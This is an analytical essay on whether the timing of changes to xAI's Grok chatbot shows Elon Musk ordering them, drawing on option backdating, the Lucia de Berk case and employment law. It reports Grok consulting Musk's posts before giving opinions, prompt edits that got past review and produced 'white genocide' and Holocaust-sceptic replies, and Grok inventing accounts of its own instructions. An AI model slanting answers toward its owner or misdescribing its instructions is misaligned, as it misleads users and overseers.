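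The test also doesn't examine timing. Koch and Posztos used a political action committee's spending as a proxy for Musk's preferences, and did not check whether any biography changed soon after he praised or attacked its subject. They compared editing rates over a whole campaign and counted edits regardless of whether they favoured the candidate. Their finding of no favouritism toward 27 candidates therefore can't show that xAI left Grok's answer on political violence alone in July 2025, but it does show that a plausible story about an owner's influence can turn out to be unsupported when researchers count all the cases.

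### Matches that survive the corrections

People who suspect Musk can accept all these corrections and still reply that, while someone who tries many comparisons will probably find one match by chance, several matches on specific points are harder to explain that way.

Several matches can rule out luck as a reasonable explanation, provided that the matches are specific. Suppose an observer writes down ten promises as Musk makes them, each about a particular answer, and later checks them all. If each has a 3 per cent chance of appearing to come true by luck, the chance that at least one does is 26 per cent, so a single success would mean little. The chance of three or more is only about 0.3 per cent, so three successes would be hard to put down to luck, even if the other seven promises failed. But if each promise is so vague that it has a 26 per cent chance of appearing to come true by luck,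 three or more will appear to do so about half the time.

This calculation requires the matches to be independent. If Musk ordered nothing, one of his promises coming true by luck should not make the next more likely to come true. The condition fails if the matches share a statement or an edit, or if the same employees are trying to please Musk each time, as may have happened in July 2025. It also fails during a burst of updates, when any promise has an unusually good chance of coming true. Two subjects that Musk usually raises together, such as media bias and "woke" answers, count as one.

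To be convincing, the matches would have to be months apart, concern unrelated questions, and occur when the company was not already rewriting the chatbot's instructions. Somebody would also have to record each of the owner's promises before knowing the result, decide in advance which chatbot answer would count as keeping it, and report the failures along with the matches.

The record from the summer of 2025 falls well short of this. Two of Musk's promises about a particular answer had a deadline. The documented prompt edit missed the deadline in "You are being updated this week", but Grok's new answer about Western civilization met the other deadline. If each promise had a 3 per cent chance of coming true by luck, at least one of the two would come true about 6 per cent of the time. With a 26 per cent chance each, that rises to about 45 per cent. Both promises became known through news coverage,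 so the count may leave out others that led to nothing.

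## What else can produce a close match

Even if a match is too close to be luck, the owner may not have ordered the change. For example, an employee may have acted unasked, the same news may have prompted both the statement and the change, or the chatbot may have looked up the owner's posts by itself.

Narrowing the match window helps against luck but not against these explanations. Let p be the chance that an unordered change falls inside the window by luck, and let s be the share of unordered changes that fall inside it for some other reason. The probability of a match without an order is then:

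s + (1 - s)p

Suppose an owner makes a certain kind of statement every 100 days, and the observer looks back one day from the chatbot's change. The probability of a match by luck, p, is then about 1 per cent. If luck were the only alternative to an order, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 100. But if one in ten unordered changes is made by an employee who has just read the statement, the probability of a match without an order rises to about 11 per cent, and the ratio can't exceed about 9. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the highest possible probability of an order falls from 96 to 70 per cent.

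An even shorter window would barely help, because p is already tiny and s may stay at 10 per cent. From the same prior odds, an accuser who wants to be 90 per cent sure would need s to be below 3 per cent. Nobody knows s for any chatbot, but at xAI it may well be higher than 3 per cent, since the company blamed unapproved edits for two of Grok's three political scandals between February and July 2025.

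Other features of a change can sometimes help where the gap doesn't:

| Explanation | Gap | Direction | Breadth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gives an order | Hours for a prompt edit, weeks for retraining | The owner's | Usually the subject of the order | Until the company reverses it |
| An employee acts unasked | As for an order | What the employee thinks the owner wants | As for an order | Short if the company objects |
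| News prompts both | Days, in either order | Either | The subject in the news | Perhaps as long as the news lasts |
| The chatbot looks up the owner's posts | Minutes or hours | Toward the owner's latest post | Questions that ask for its opinion | Until the owner posts something different |
| An update has a side effect | Any | Any, and often too far | Often unrelated subjects | Until somebody notices |
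| The change prompts the statement | The change comes first | Any | Any | Any |
| The company had already planned the change | Set by the release date | As planned | Wide for a new model | Lasting |

### An employee acts without an order

xAI's Igor Babuschkin said that an employee acting alone wrote the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that reviewers apparently missed the edit before a larger update went live.

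This is the company's own account, but it is easy to believe. A few days earlier, Grok had told users that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called that a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI quickly stopped it by adding an instruction to the prompt. An employee who then saw Grok name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation had a recent, approved example of how the company handled insulting answers about the same two men, and could have made the next edit without an order.

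Employees who guess at Musk's wishes read the same posts and see the same embarrassing answers as employees who receive instructions. Either group could make the same edit in the same week, so we can't tell from the timing whether Musk ordered it.

A quick reversal proves little about intent, because a company would probably withdraw an owner's order once it became an embarrassment, just as it would remove an edit it objected to. xAI removed the edit in this case. On 24 February, Grok told Nolan that Musk amplified disinformation but was "not the top dog". Euronews (2025) found that by 3 March it was naming him without hedging.

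The new answer didn't last, either. By 13 April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 were answering that it was difficult to identify the biggest spreader of misinformation, however The Decoder phrased the question. xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other hidden control (*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). Since both models gave the same answer, the cause is more likely to be something they shared, such as unpublished instructions or their search results. If xAI made the change on purpose, the employee in February had understood the company's wishes better than Babuschkin admitted.

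According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Business Insider reviewed internal documents that advised the people who label Grok's training examples to mark any that expressed "woke ideology". Staff who follow a standing policy like this don't need a new remark from Musk, and their work will tend to agree with his remarks whenever they do it. Musk may well be responsible for the policy, but the date of his latest post would then be irrelevant.

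The "white genocide" replies of May 2025 are harder to attribute. xAI said that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes the statement and notes that it does not identify who made the edit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said the edit had bypassed its review process and promised checks to stop "xAI employees" from doing this again. That implies an employee was responsible. But xAI had by then finished what it called a thorough investigation, and it neither named the editor nor disclosed the exact change.

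In February, xAI had at least described the person and denied that Musk took part. The May statement, as Platformer quotes it, includes no such denial, and the word "unauthorized" doesn't imply one. If Musk had told an engineer to make the edit at once, and the engineer had skipped the review, the edit would still have broken the company's rules. There is no evidence that this happened, but xAI's account doesn't rule it out.

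The Register's *Whodunit?* (2025) says it is more likely that an employee was trying to please Musk, or perhaps that a rebel wanted to bring his views bad publicity. A rebel would have good reason to choose one of Musk's favourite subjects and a week when it was in the news, so sabotage could match Musk's statements as closely as obedience would.

The edit was far too broad. *The Day Grok Told Everyone About 'White Genocide'* (The Atlantic, 2025) reports that Grok brought up South Africa in reply to questions about a video of a small pig and about who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet at a basketball game. NBC News counted more than 20 such replies, according to The Daily Beast. Grok generated the explanation that its prompt told it to include the subject "even if the query is unrelated". That would explain the breadth, but chatbots often generate false accounts of their own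 instructions. Some of the replies also called the genocide claim "highly debated" and cited court rulings against it, which Musk is unlikely to have wanted. This suggests that somebody made the edit in a hurry and didn't test it, but that person could have been an engineer rushing to carry out an order.

### The same news prompts both

Musk posts about South Africa in bursts, often when the country is already in the news. Musk Watch, a publication that scrutinises him, dates his first post about "white genocide" to July 2023. Three months earlier, South Africa's communications minister had said that Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, would have to follow the country's rules on Black ownership. After a couple of posts in early 2024, Musk largely dropped the subject until 9 February 2025, when he called the South African government "tacitly genocidal". Fortune (2025) reports that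 Trump had issued an executive order on South Africa two days earlier.

The order led to a refugee programme for white South Africans. The first group of 59 people flew out on Sunday 11 May and landed near Washington on Monday 12 May. Trump told reporters that day that he was admitting them because of the "genocide that's taking place" (Lee, Santana and Magome, 2025, *Trump says administration welcomed 59 white South Africans as refugees*). Somebody edited Grok's prompt within two days of his remarks.

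The refugees' arrival is a good explanation of why someone editing the prompt would choose South Africa that week, whoever that person was. The idea of a white genocide had been "percolating in U.S. culture" (Gizmodo, 2025). News alone can't explain the replies about a pig, because a search about a pig would not turn up farm murders. xAI also admitted that somebody had changed the prompt, so the news would have had to affect the replies by influencing that person.

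That person could still have been Musk, or somebody acting on his orders. But the timing loses most of its value as evidence, because the news will prompt both his posts on a subject and other people's edits on it within the same few days.

Suppose that one week in ten is a news week for a certain subject, and that the owner is 90 per cent likely to have posted about it in the previous three days in a news week, compared with 10 per cent in other weeks. Suppose also that employees acting without orders are ten times as likely to edit the chatbot's answers on the subject in a news week as in any other week.

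On a randomly chosen date, the chance of a recent post is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. But 53 per cent of the employees' edits fall in news weeks, so the chance that one of their edits follows a recent post is about 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1, or 52 per cent. An observer who used the 18 per cent figure would put the upper limit on the likelihood ratio at 5.6, when it is actually 1.9. If the observer knows that the edit came in a news week, the chance of a recent post is 90 per cent, and the limit falls to 1.1.

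It is hard to establish what Musk posted just before the edit of 14 May. Daily Kos' *Musk's AI bot can't stop babbling about the white genocide myth* reports that he shared a post about white crosses that supposedly commemorated murdered farmers one day before Grok's replies. Daily Kos is a partisan site, and neither Platformer nor The Atlantic mentions the post in describing the background. The Register quotes a Grok reply about "the crosses in the X post" while discussing Musk's posts from March. Daily Kos may have got the date wrong, or Musk may have shared something similar twice. A claim that Grok changed the day after Musk raised the subject would depend on this one report.

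If the news was a common cause, and changed Grok's answers through the material it found online, then other chatbots that search the web might also have shifted on South Africa, and the shift should have faded as the story did. But the off-topic replies stopped within hours, while the refugee story was still running, which fits the removal of an edit much better.

### The chatbot looks up its owner's views

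Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok wrote in its displayed reasoning that it had no personal opinions. It then searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. After retrieving 10 web pages and 19 posts, it answered "Israel".

Willison had paid for an account to try this, and he reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, had documented it before him. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of Grok's 64 citations in one answer about the conflict concerned Musk's views. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) reports that users saw the behaviour in new conversations, with no earlier messages that could have steered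 Grok toward Musk.

But the results varied. Another user saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of the two sides despite the one-word limit. The Decoder reports that Grok didn't look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, and in tests by the news agency AFP, most answers did not cite him.

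When AFP asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok looked at polls, then checked Musk's posts and noted that "Elon's latest messages on X don't mention the mayoral election", according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. It then tried to work out what he would think, and remarked that Zohran Mamdani's proposal for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision". If Musk had endorsed a candidate that afternoon, Grok might have given a different answer by the evening. An outsider would have seen Grok move toward its owner's view within hours of his statement, even though nobody had ordered the change.

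A complaint could have the same effect, since it is also a post by Musk that Grok can find. Staff need time to read a complaint, write a new instruction and deploy it, but a search takes seconds, so a shorter gap is not always better evidence of an order. If an answer changes ten minutes after the owner's post, and the chatbot often searches for his posts, the search is the better explanation.

The change should also differ from an edit in other ways. It should affect questions that ask for the chatbot's own view more than neutral ones. It should disappear when the chatbot can't search and reverse if the owner changes his mind.

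Grok's system prompt didn't tell it to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it often checks Musk's views when a user wants an opinion. Willison thought there was "a good chance" that nobody had intended this. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later, but Willison had already published his, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

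xAI's promise of a fix to the model suggests that the habit came from training, but not whether somebody had trained Grok to agree with Musk or the model had picked up the habit by accident. By 15 July, besides telling Grok to form its views independently of Musk's, the company had told it to distrust outside sources about its own "identity, behavior, or preferences" and to avoid searching in those cases, as Willison, in *xAI*, records. If these instructions worked, matches within a few hours of Musk's posts should have become rarer afterwards. A sharp drop would be good evidence that searches had caused many of the earlier ones.

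### An accident during an update

The searches appear to be a different problem from the antisemitic posts Grok produced days earlier, as The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes. xAI blamed those posts on an accident, the code update that revived old instructions at about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget reports that, besides the line about offending people who are politically correct, the old instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

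xAI says it identified these lines through ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part causes a behaviour. It concluded that they had made Grok go along with hateful posts when it should have refused.

Outsiders can check some of xAI's account. xAI says the update was live for 16 hours, which would mean until about 3pm Pacific time, or 6pm Eastern, on 8 July. Czopek reports that at about that time Grok was describing its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error". Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits an instruction to reflect users' tone, although he did not mention old code. But xAI's account doesn't explain the inflammatory replies that Grok posted over the holiday weekend, before the update.

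Outsiders also can't see where the old instructions came from. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people is absent from xAI's published prompt history, so the public record doesn't show who wrote it, when, or why the company stopped using it. Somebody must have written it on purpose, possibly because Musk asked for something like it. If the update later restored it by mistake, Grok's behaviour on 8 July reflected an old intention, but nobody chose the date it began. A match with a recent statement would then be a coincidence, even if the owner had once wanted that slant.

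The published prompt edit of 6 July instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and the code update came 31 hours later. By Pacific dates, Musk's announcement of 4 July came two days before the edit and three days before the code update. An observer who counts any change within three days of an announcement as a match would match this one to both.

The content of the instructions doesn't distinguish the prompt edit from the software bug either. Musk had not specified what xAI had improved, and both instructions resemble his request of 21 June for "politically incorrect" facts. If a gap of two days is evidence that he ordered the edit, a gap of three days is nearly as good evidence that he ordered the bug. Before xAI published its account, anyone who saw the posts of 8 July would probably have blamed the edit, because it was the only change they could see. The edit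 may have contributed, but the dates don't show how much.

An edit can also have side effects on subjects that the editor never considered. On 15 May, the day after the South Africa edit, Grok said it was sceptical that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. The Decoder suggests that the edit instructed Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust. If so, a recent remark by Musk about the Holocaust would not explain Grok's answer.

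That explanation is incomplete, though. Grok had stopped bringing up South Africa the previous afternoon, so the edit should no longer have been in force. The official prompt that xAI then published, which The Register quotes, already contained instructions for Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Those instructions could have produced the Holocaust answer without the unauthorised edit.

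A side effect needn't favour the owner or anyone else. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, attributes this to an apparent attempt to avoid the opposite bias, such as showing only men when a user asks for lawyers. Google probably wanted more varied pictures, but it can't have wanted these, which overshot so far that few people could have thought they were intended. A smaller overshoot in a direction the owner favoured would be easy to mistake for the result of an order.

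### The owner speaks second, or knows what is coming

Sometimes the change prompts the statement. The Atlantic reports that on the morning of 15 May, less than 24 hours after Grok had stopped talking about white genocide, Musk shared several posts suggesting widespread discrimination and violence against Afrikaners. Those posts can't have caused an edit made the day before. He may have been reacting to the publicity about Grok or to the refugee news, or he may have returned to a favourite subject. An observer who accepted statements made up to two days before or after the change would still count the posts as a match.

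Working out which came first requires a reliable date for when the change began. xAI dated the edit to the early morning of 14 May, but Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) mentioned screenshots of similar replies from "the past few days", which Axios could not immediately verify. If any of those replies were genuine and older than 14 May, something other than that edit had already affected Grok. They might even predate the post about crosses, which Daily Kos dated to 13 May. Many of the original replies soon disappeared from X, which makes this harder to check.

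Owners are also more likely to comment when their chatbot is misbehaving, which is when the company is most likely to be working on it. When Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok's excessive compliance was "being addressed", he was describing work already under way. An observer who read the post as a promise and a later fix as its result would have the order of events wrong.

Grok 4 came out the same day, within hours of Musk's remark. Czopek reports that xAI had planned the release before Grok's posts about Hitler, so neither the scandal nor Musk's remark about it can have started the project. Someone who looked only at the timing could still mistake the replacement of a whole model for a very thorough response to the remark.

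The earlier plan doesn't rule out Musk's influence on Grok 4's slant. He may have asked for that slant months before, and he did ask X users for training material in June. Employers also answer claims of retaliation with evidence that a plan came first, but such evidence shows only that a later statement didn't start the change. To learn what Musk intended for Grok 4, an outsider would need to look at decisions made during its development, when he may have said nothing in public.

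Release schedules can produce a series of matches. An owner usually knows when a new version is due and has a commercial reason to talk about it beforehand. If he says before each release that the chatbot will be less biased, every release will follow a promise by a few days, including any that changes the slant by accident. Repeated matches would then add little evidence of intent, because the schedule would place a promise shortly before each change whether or not the change was intended.

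An owner can cause a close match without intending the slant. If he complains about the current version and staff respond by releasing a finished model a week early, his complaint made the change happen sooner, but the new model already had its slant before he complained.

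## How finance, medicine and the law have judged suspicious timing

Financial economists have shown, mostly from dates, that companies were manipulating their executives' pay, though they couldn't tell which grants were false. They had a large sample and a test on which the guilty and innocent explanations predicted different results. In the Netherlands, an argument from timing helped to convict a nurse of murders that a later court decided she had not committed. Investigators in that case started with a suspect and then looked for incidents that fitted her.

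### Stock options with convenient dates

A stock option lets an executive buy shares in the company later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. The lower the price that day, the more the option is worth. If the shares cost $30 three weeks ago and $40 today, a company that secretly writes the earlier date on the grant gives the executive an immediate gain of $10 a share.

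*Good Timing* (Yermack, 1997) examined 620 stock option grants to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. In the 50 trading days after a grant, the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2 per cent on average. Yermack concluded that executives were getting their options shortly before good news. On this view, the executives knew the news was coming and the grant dates were genuine.

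Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, used a much larger sample of 5,977 grants from 1992 to 2002. He focused on the 1,668 that clearly didn't follow a yearly schedule, because somebody could have chosen their dates. Compared with a standard model's predictions, the shares fell about 3 per cent in the 30 trading days before these grants and rose nearly 4 per cent in the 30 days after. Luck is a poor explanation, since lucky and unlucky dates should roughly cancel out over so many grants.

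Inside knowledge was a better explanation, but Lie found that the part of the shares' returns that came from the wider market was also unusually low before the grants and unusually high afterwards. An executive may well know that his own company is about to report good profits, but he is much less likely to know that the whole market will rise next week. Lie suggested that companies were picking the dates with hindsight, a practice now called backdating, though he couldn't rule out that some insiders could forecast the market.

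A change in the law made a better test possible. Companies had often reported grants months after making them, once the financial year had ended. From 29 August 2002, executives had to report a grant to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, saw that the rival explanations now led to different predictions.

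Backdating requires a delay between granting options and reporting them. A company that must report within two days can choose among only the last two or three prices, so if backdating caused the pattern, the two-day rule should have mostly eliminated it. The rule does not hinder an executive who knows that good news is coming, or a company that holds back good news until after the grant. Both can report the grant the next day, and the options will still gain value when the shares rise. If either of these explanations were right, the pattern should have survived the rule, and it might even have strengthened, since it had been growing for years. If the timing were pure luck, there would be no average pattern in either period.

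The pattern shrank by about 80 per cent after the rule. Before the rule, shares in large companies fell 5.6 per cent relative to the model in the 30 days up to a grant and rose 3.7 per cent in the 30 days after. Under the rule, the fall and the rise were each only about 1 per cent.

One objection is that the rule arrived soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when executives had other reasons to behave better. So Heron and Lie also compared grants made under the new rule, some of which executives reported promptly and some of which they reported late:

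| Trading days from grant to report | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or less | 670 | -0.4% | 0.3% |
| Two | 1,856 | -1.2% | 1.9% |
| Three | 546 | -1.8% | 2.6% |
| More than three | 663 | -3.1% | 7.3% |

For grants reported within a day, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The pattern gets stronger as the reporting delay grows. A change in the corporate climate can't easily explain this, because all of these grants came after the scandals.

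The second comparison has its own weakness, because executives chose when to file. Perhaps those who filed promptly were more honest and would not have exploited inside knowledge either. That objection is weaker against the first comparison, because executives didn't choose the date of the new rule. The timing of the unusual returns also favours backdating. When executives reported after two days, these returns came almost entirely in the few days around the grant, where a two-day delay leaves room to cheat. The one exception was a small rise on the day after the report, which backdating can't have produced. Heron and Lie suggest that investors were buying because they had learned of the grant, but the study found no matching jump in trading.

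This is about as strong as evidence from timing gets, and it still says little about any particular grant. In a later study, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common manipulation was among 39,888 grants. Without manipulation, shares should do worse after a grant than before it about half the time. If a fraction p of grants are manipulated, and shares always do better after those, the fraction q that do worse is:

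q = 0.5 × (1 - p), so p = 1 - 2q

They estimated that 23 per cent of unscheduled grants priced at the market were manipulated before the rule. They assumed that shares did better after every manipulated grant than before it, and that the same was true of half the other grants. Shares would then have done better after 61.5 per cent of all these grants, so a grant that fitted the pattern had a 23/61.5, or 37 per cent, chance of being manipulated. A sharper fall and rise would have been more suspicious, but Lie had already warned that backdating was "hard, if not impossible, to prove" in individual cases by this method.

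Investigators who could read company records found stronger evidence. Heron and Lie's first study describes an SEC inquiry that identified 49 backdated grants at Mercury Interactive. The SEC also alleged that an administrator at Peregrine Systems had looked back over the period between board meetings and chosen the day with the lowest share price. That is direct evidence of intent, whether or not anyone had noticed the pattern in share prices.

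Grok has only a handful of matches, not thousands. No rule has taken away Musk's means of ordering changes while leaving eager employees, news events and release schedules as they were. Without something like that, we would expect the same dates whether or not Musk ordered the changes.

### Incidents on a nurse's shifts

Lucia de Berk was a Dutch nurse who worked at a children's hospital and on two wards of another hospital in The Hague. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a Royal Statistical Society report, colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality before she came under investigation. Police arrested her in December 2001. In 2003 a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven.

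The case began with a match in time. Investigators counted "incidents", roughly meaning emergencies in which a patient needed resuscitation, and compared them with the staff roster. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give the figures that the court's expert used:

| | Children's hospital | Ward 41 | Ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
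| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents on her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

At the children's hospital, the nurse worked 14 per cent of the shifts and was present at every incident. The expert, Henk Elffers, calculated that the probability of this was about 1 in 9 million if incidents fell on shifts at random. He multiplied that by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have attracted suspicion, and got about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied by the probabilities for the other two wards, about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14, and arrived at 1 in 342 million.

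Multiplying the probabilities was a mistake because it makes anyone who has worked in enough places look guilty, as Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*. Suppose a nurse with an average record worked on ten wards, and on each one she had an even chance of seeing at least as many incidents as she did. Multiplying those ten probabilities gives 1 in 1,024. Elffers treated anything below 1 in 1,000 as too unlikely to be chance, so he would have ruled out chance in her case.

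Another problem is that Elffers based the 1 in 73 on a single shift on ward 41, during which one incident happened. He didn't know that De Berk had worked three shifts there.

If we pool the three wards, as Gill and colleagues do, the probability of her seeing 14 or more of the 27 incidents is about 1 in 3.8 million. That is still too small for correcting the multiplication to have saved her. The way the investigators had obtained the 27 incidents was a worse problem.

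Investigators in the de Berk case had no formal definition of an incident, and relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew whom the police suspected. Gill and colleagues report that the investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relabelled others without clear reasons. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classed incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been there. Her presence at the suspicious incidents was then treated as remarkable.

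The way doctors choose which emergencies to call suspicious can by itself produce a perfect match with one nurse's shifts. Suppose that 58 ambiguous emergencies happen on a ward, and that they have nothing to do with any nurse. One nurse works 14 per cent of the shifts, so about eight of the emergencies happen on hers. If doctors call an emergency suspicious only when she was present, the record will show about eight suspicious incidents, all on her shifts.

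Much milder selection is enough to wreck the calculation. Gill and colleagues worked out what would happen if investigators at the children's hospital had missed a few incidents among the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work:

| Missed incidents | Probability of eight or more on her shifts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9,043,864 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,137,586 |
| 2 | 1 in 257,538 |
| 4 | 1 in 29,989 |
| 6 | 1 in 6,329 |
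| 8 | 1 in 1,889 |

Counting six forgotten incidents makes the coincidence about 1,400 times more likely. Anyone who lists only the changes to Grok that followed a remark by Musk is collecting data in the same way.

Even the claim that the ward had an unusual number of incidents was doubtful. It had none in the previous year, but in the year before that it had more than the total that caused alarm. The investigators didn't know this because the ward had a different name then and the hospital's director had not told them.

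To avoid using the same data twice, Meester and colleagues excluded the children's hospital, where the suspicion had started, and tested only the other two wards. Treating those as a single ward, they found a probability of 0.0038 that the nurse would have seen so many incidents by chance. When they allowed for incidents being more common on one ward than on the other, the probability rose to 0.022, or about 1 in 45. (They used a slightly wrong total for the shifts on ward 41, but correcting it makes little difference.) They regarded this as weak evidence that incidents were more frequent on her shifts, and not as evidence that she had caused them. Even this may overstate the case against her, because investigators had gathered the incidents on those wards when she was already a suspect.

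Gill and colleagues objected to a different assumption, that an innocent nurse is as likely as any other to experience an incident. Nurses decide when to call a doctor, which is what starts an incident, and some call sooner than others. Some also work more nights or weekends, when more patients die. So they let the rate vary between nurses. An average nurse with de Berk's 201 shifts would see 201 × 27/1,734, or 3.13, incidents. If the rates follow an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a few high ones, the probability of 14 or more is:

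(3.13 / 4.13)^14 ≈ 0.021

That is about 1 in 49, so among 490 innocent nurses who had worked as many shifts, around ten would have a record at least as bad.

Gill and colleagues do not claim that 1 in 49 is the true figure. It depends on how much nurses' rates differ, which nobody had measured, and the exponential distribution assumes that they differ a lot. Under that assumption, in two out of three pairs of nurses, one would have at least twice the other's rate. But a reasonable change to one assumption had made an apparently impossible result only mildly unusual, so the court should not have relied on the original number.

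The court may also have misunderstood the number. Elffers had calculated how probable the match was if only chance was at work. Meester and colleagues suspect that the judges took it as the probability that only chance was at work. The judges would have needed prior odds to get from the first probability to the second.

Aart de Vos, an econometrician, put the prior odds that a nurse was a murderer at 1 in 100,000 and gave each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio: 7,000 for the incidents on her shifts, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about a compulsion, and 1/2 for the fact that she never confessed. Multiplying these gives odds of 8.75 to 1, or about 90 per cent, which de Vos thought too low to convict anybody. Meester and colleagues reply that such numbers can hardly be justified, and they are right that small changes would alter the answer a great deal.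 But the calculation does show how much the case depended on evidence other than timing. With the ratio of 7,000 alone, the odds of guilt would have been 7 to 100, or less than 7 per cent.

The appeal court said that it had not based its verdict on statistics, but Gill and colleagues argue that it had only stopped using numbers. The court held that the prosecution had to prove only one or two murders convincingly, and that it could treat the others as proven because so many incidents on one nurse's shifts were "very improbable". The coincidence therefore made up for weak evidence in the other cases. A writer does something similar by treating one well-supported example of Musk's influence as proof of several poorly supported ones.

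De Berk left prison in 2008 while her case was being reopened, and a court acquitted her in 2010. Criticism of the statistics had kept the case in public view, but Dutch law required a new fact before it could be reopened. The Royal Statistical Society's report credits further medical evidence as well as the doubts about the original case. If the patients had died naturally, there had been no murders, whatever the roster showed about her shifts.

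The society doesn't conclude that investigators should ignore such patterns. The Royal Statistical Society (2022) noted that the British doctor Harold Shipman really had murdered his patients, and that statisticians argued routine monitoring of deaths could have saved some of them. Such monitoring also avoids the main fault in the de Berk investigation, because it counts every death before anybody has a suspect. In *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases*, the society mainly asks all sides in these cases to consult professional statisticians and call only properly qualified experts.

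### How close is close enough in employment law

American courts face a version of this question when an employee complains of discrimination and then suffers a setback at work. The employer may have retaliated, which is illegal, or may have had another reason. The Supreme Court considered this kind of timing in Clark County School District v. Breeden (2001).

Shirley Breeden sued her employer, a Nevada school district, on 1 April 1997, and it transferred her to another post the following month. Her supervisor had told a union official on 10 April that she was considering transferring Breeden, and the district received the lawsuit the next day. The court held that an employer need not suspend a planned transfer on learning of a lawsuit, and that going ahead with what it had already been considering, even if it had not finally decided, was "no evidence whatever of causality".

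Breeden also pointed to an official letter giving her permission to sue, issued about three months before the supervisor mentioned the transfer. The court saw no sign that the supervisor had known about the letter. If she had, she had presumably also known about the original complaint to the authorities, which was 20 months old by then, and the court said a gap that long suggested no causality at all. The justices observed that courts that accept timing alone as enough for an initial case require it to be "very close", and they cited decisions that had rejected gaps of three and four months.

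The court measured the gap from when the decision-maker learned of the complaint, because nobody can retaliate against something they haven't heard of. For a chatbot, the gap would start when the person who made the edit learned what the owner wanted. This may have been well before the public statement, if the owner had already told staff in private. The court's starting point is more useful here than its timescale, since it didn't set a number of days and the months it discussed would be a poor guide to a system prompt that staff can edit in minutes.

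The ruling on earlier plans is harder to apply fairly, because "considering" is a broad term and a company is usually considering many changes to its chatbot. A remark from the owner could turn one of them into a decision. In Breeden's case there was a dated conversation about the particular transfer, and a company that claims an earlier plan should be able to produce similar evidence.

Close timing also has a limited role in these cases. It can get an employee past the first stage, after which the employer gives a reason for its action and the employee can try to show that the reason is false. By then the employee's lawyers can usually demand emails and question managers under oath. Someone who notices that Grok changed two days after a post by Musk has reached only the first stage and cannot demand xAI's records.

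### The day Musk endorsed Trump

The nearest precedent concerns X, which Musk also owns. In 2024, the Australian media researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic asked whether X had begun to favour his posts during the presidential campaign. Their paper, *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, compares engagement with his account to engagement with other prominent users' accounts.

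Graham and Andrejevic searched engagement data from X for a structural break, a date at which the typical level jumps and stays different. They found one around 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. After the break, views of Musk's posts were up by about 138 per cent, likes by about 187 per cent and reposts by about 238 per cent. Engagement with the other accounts in the study rose too, but by less. Graham and Andrejevic suggested that X might have adjusted its algorithm in Musk's favour.

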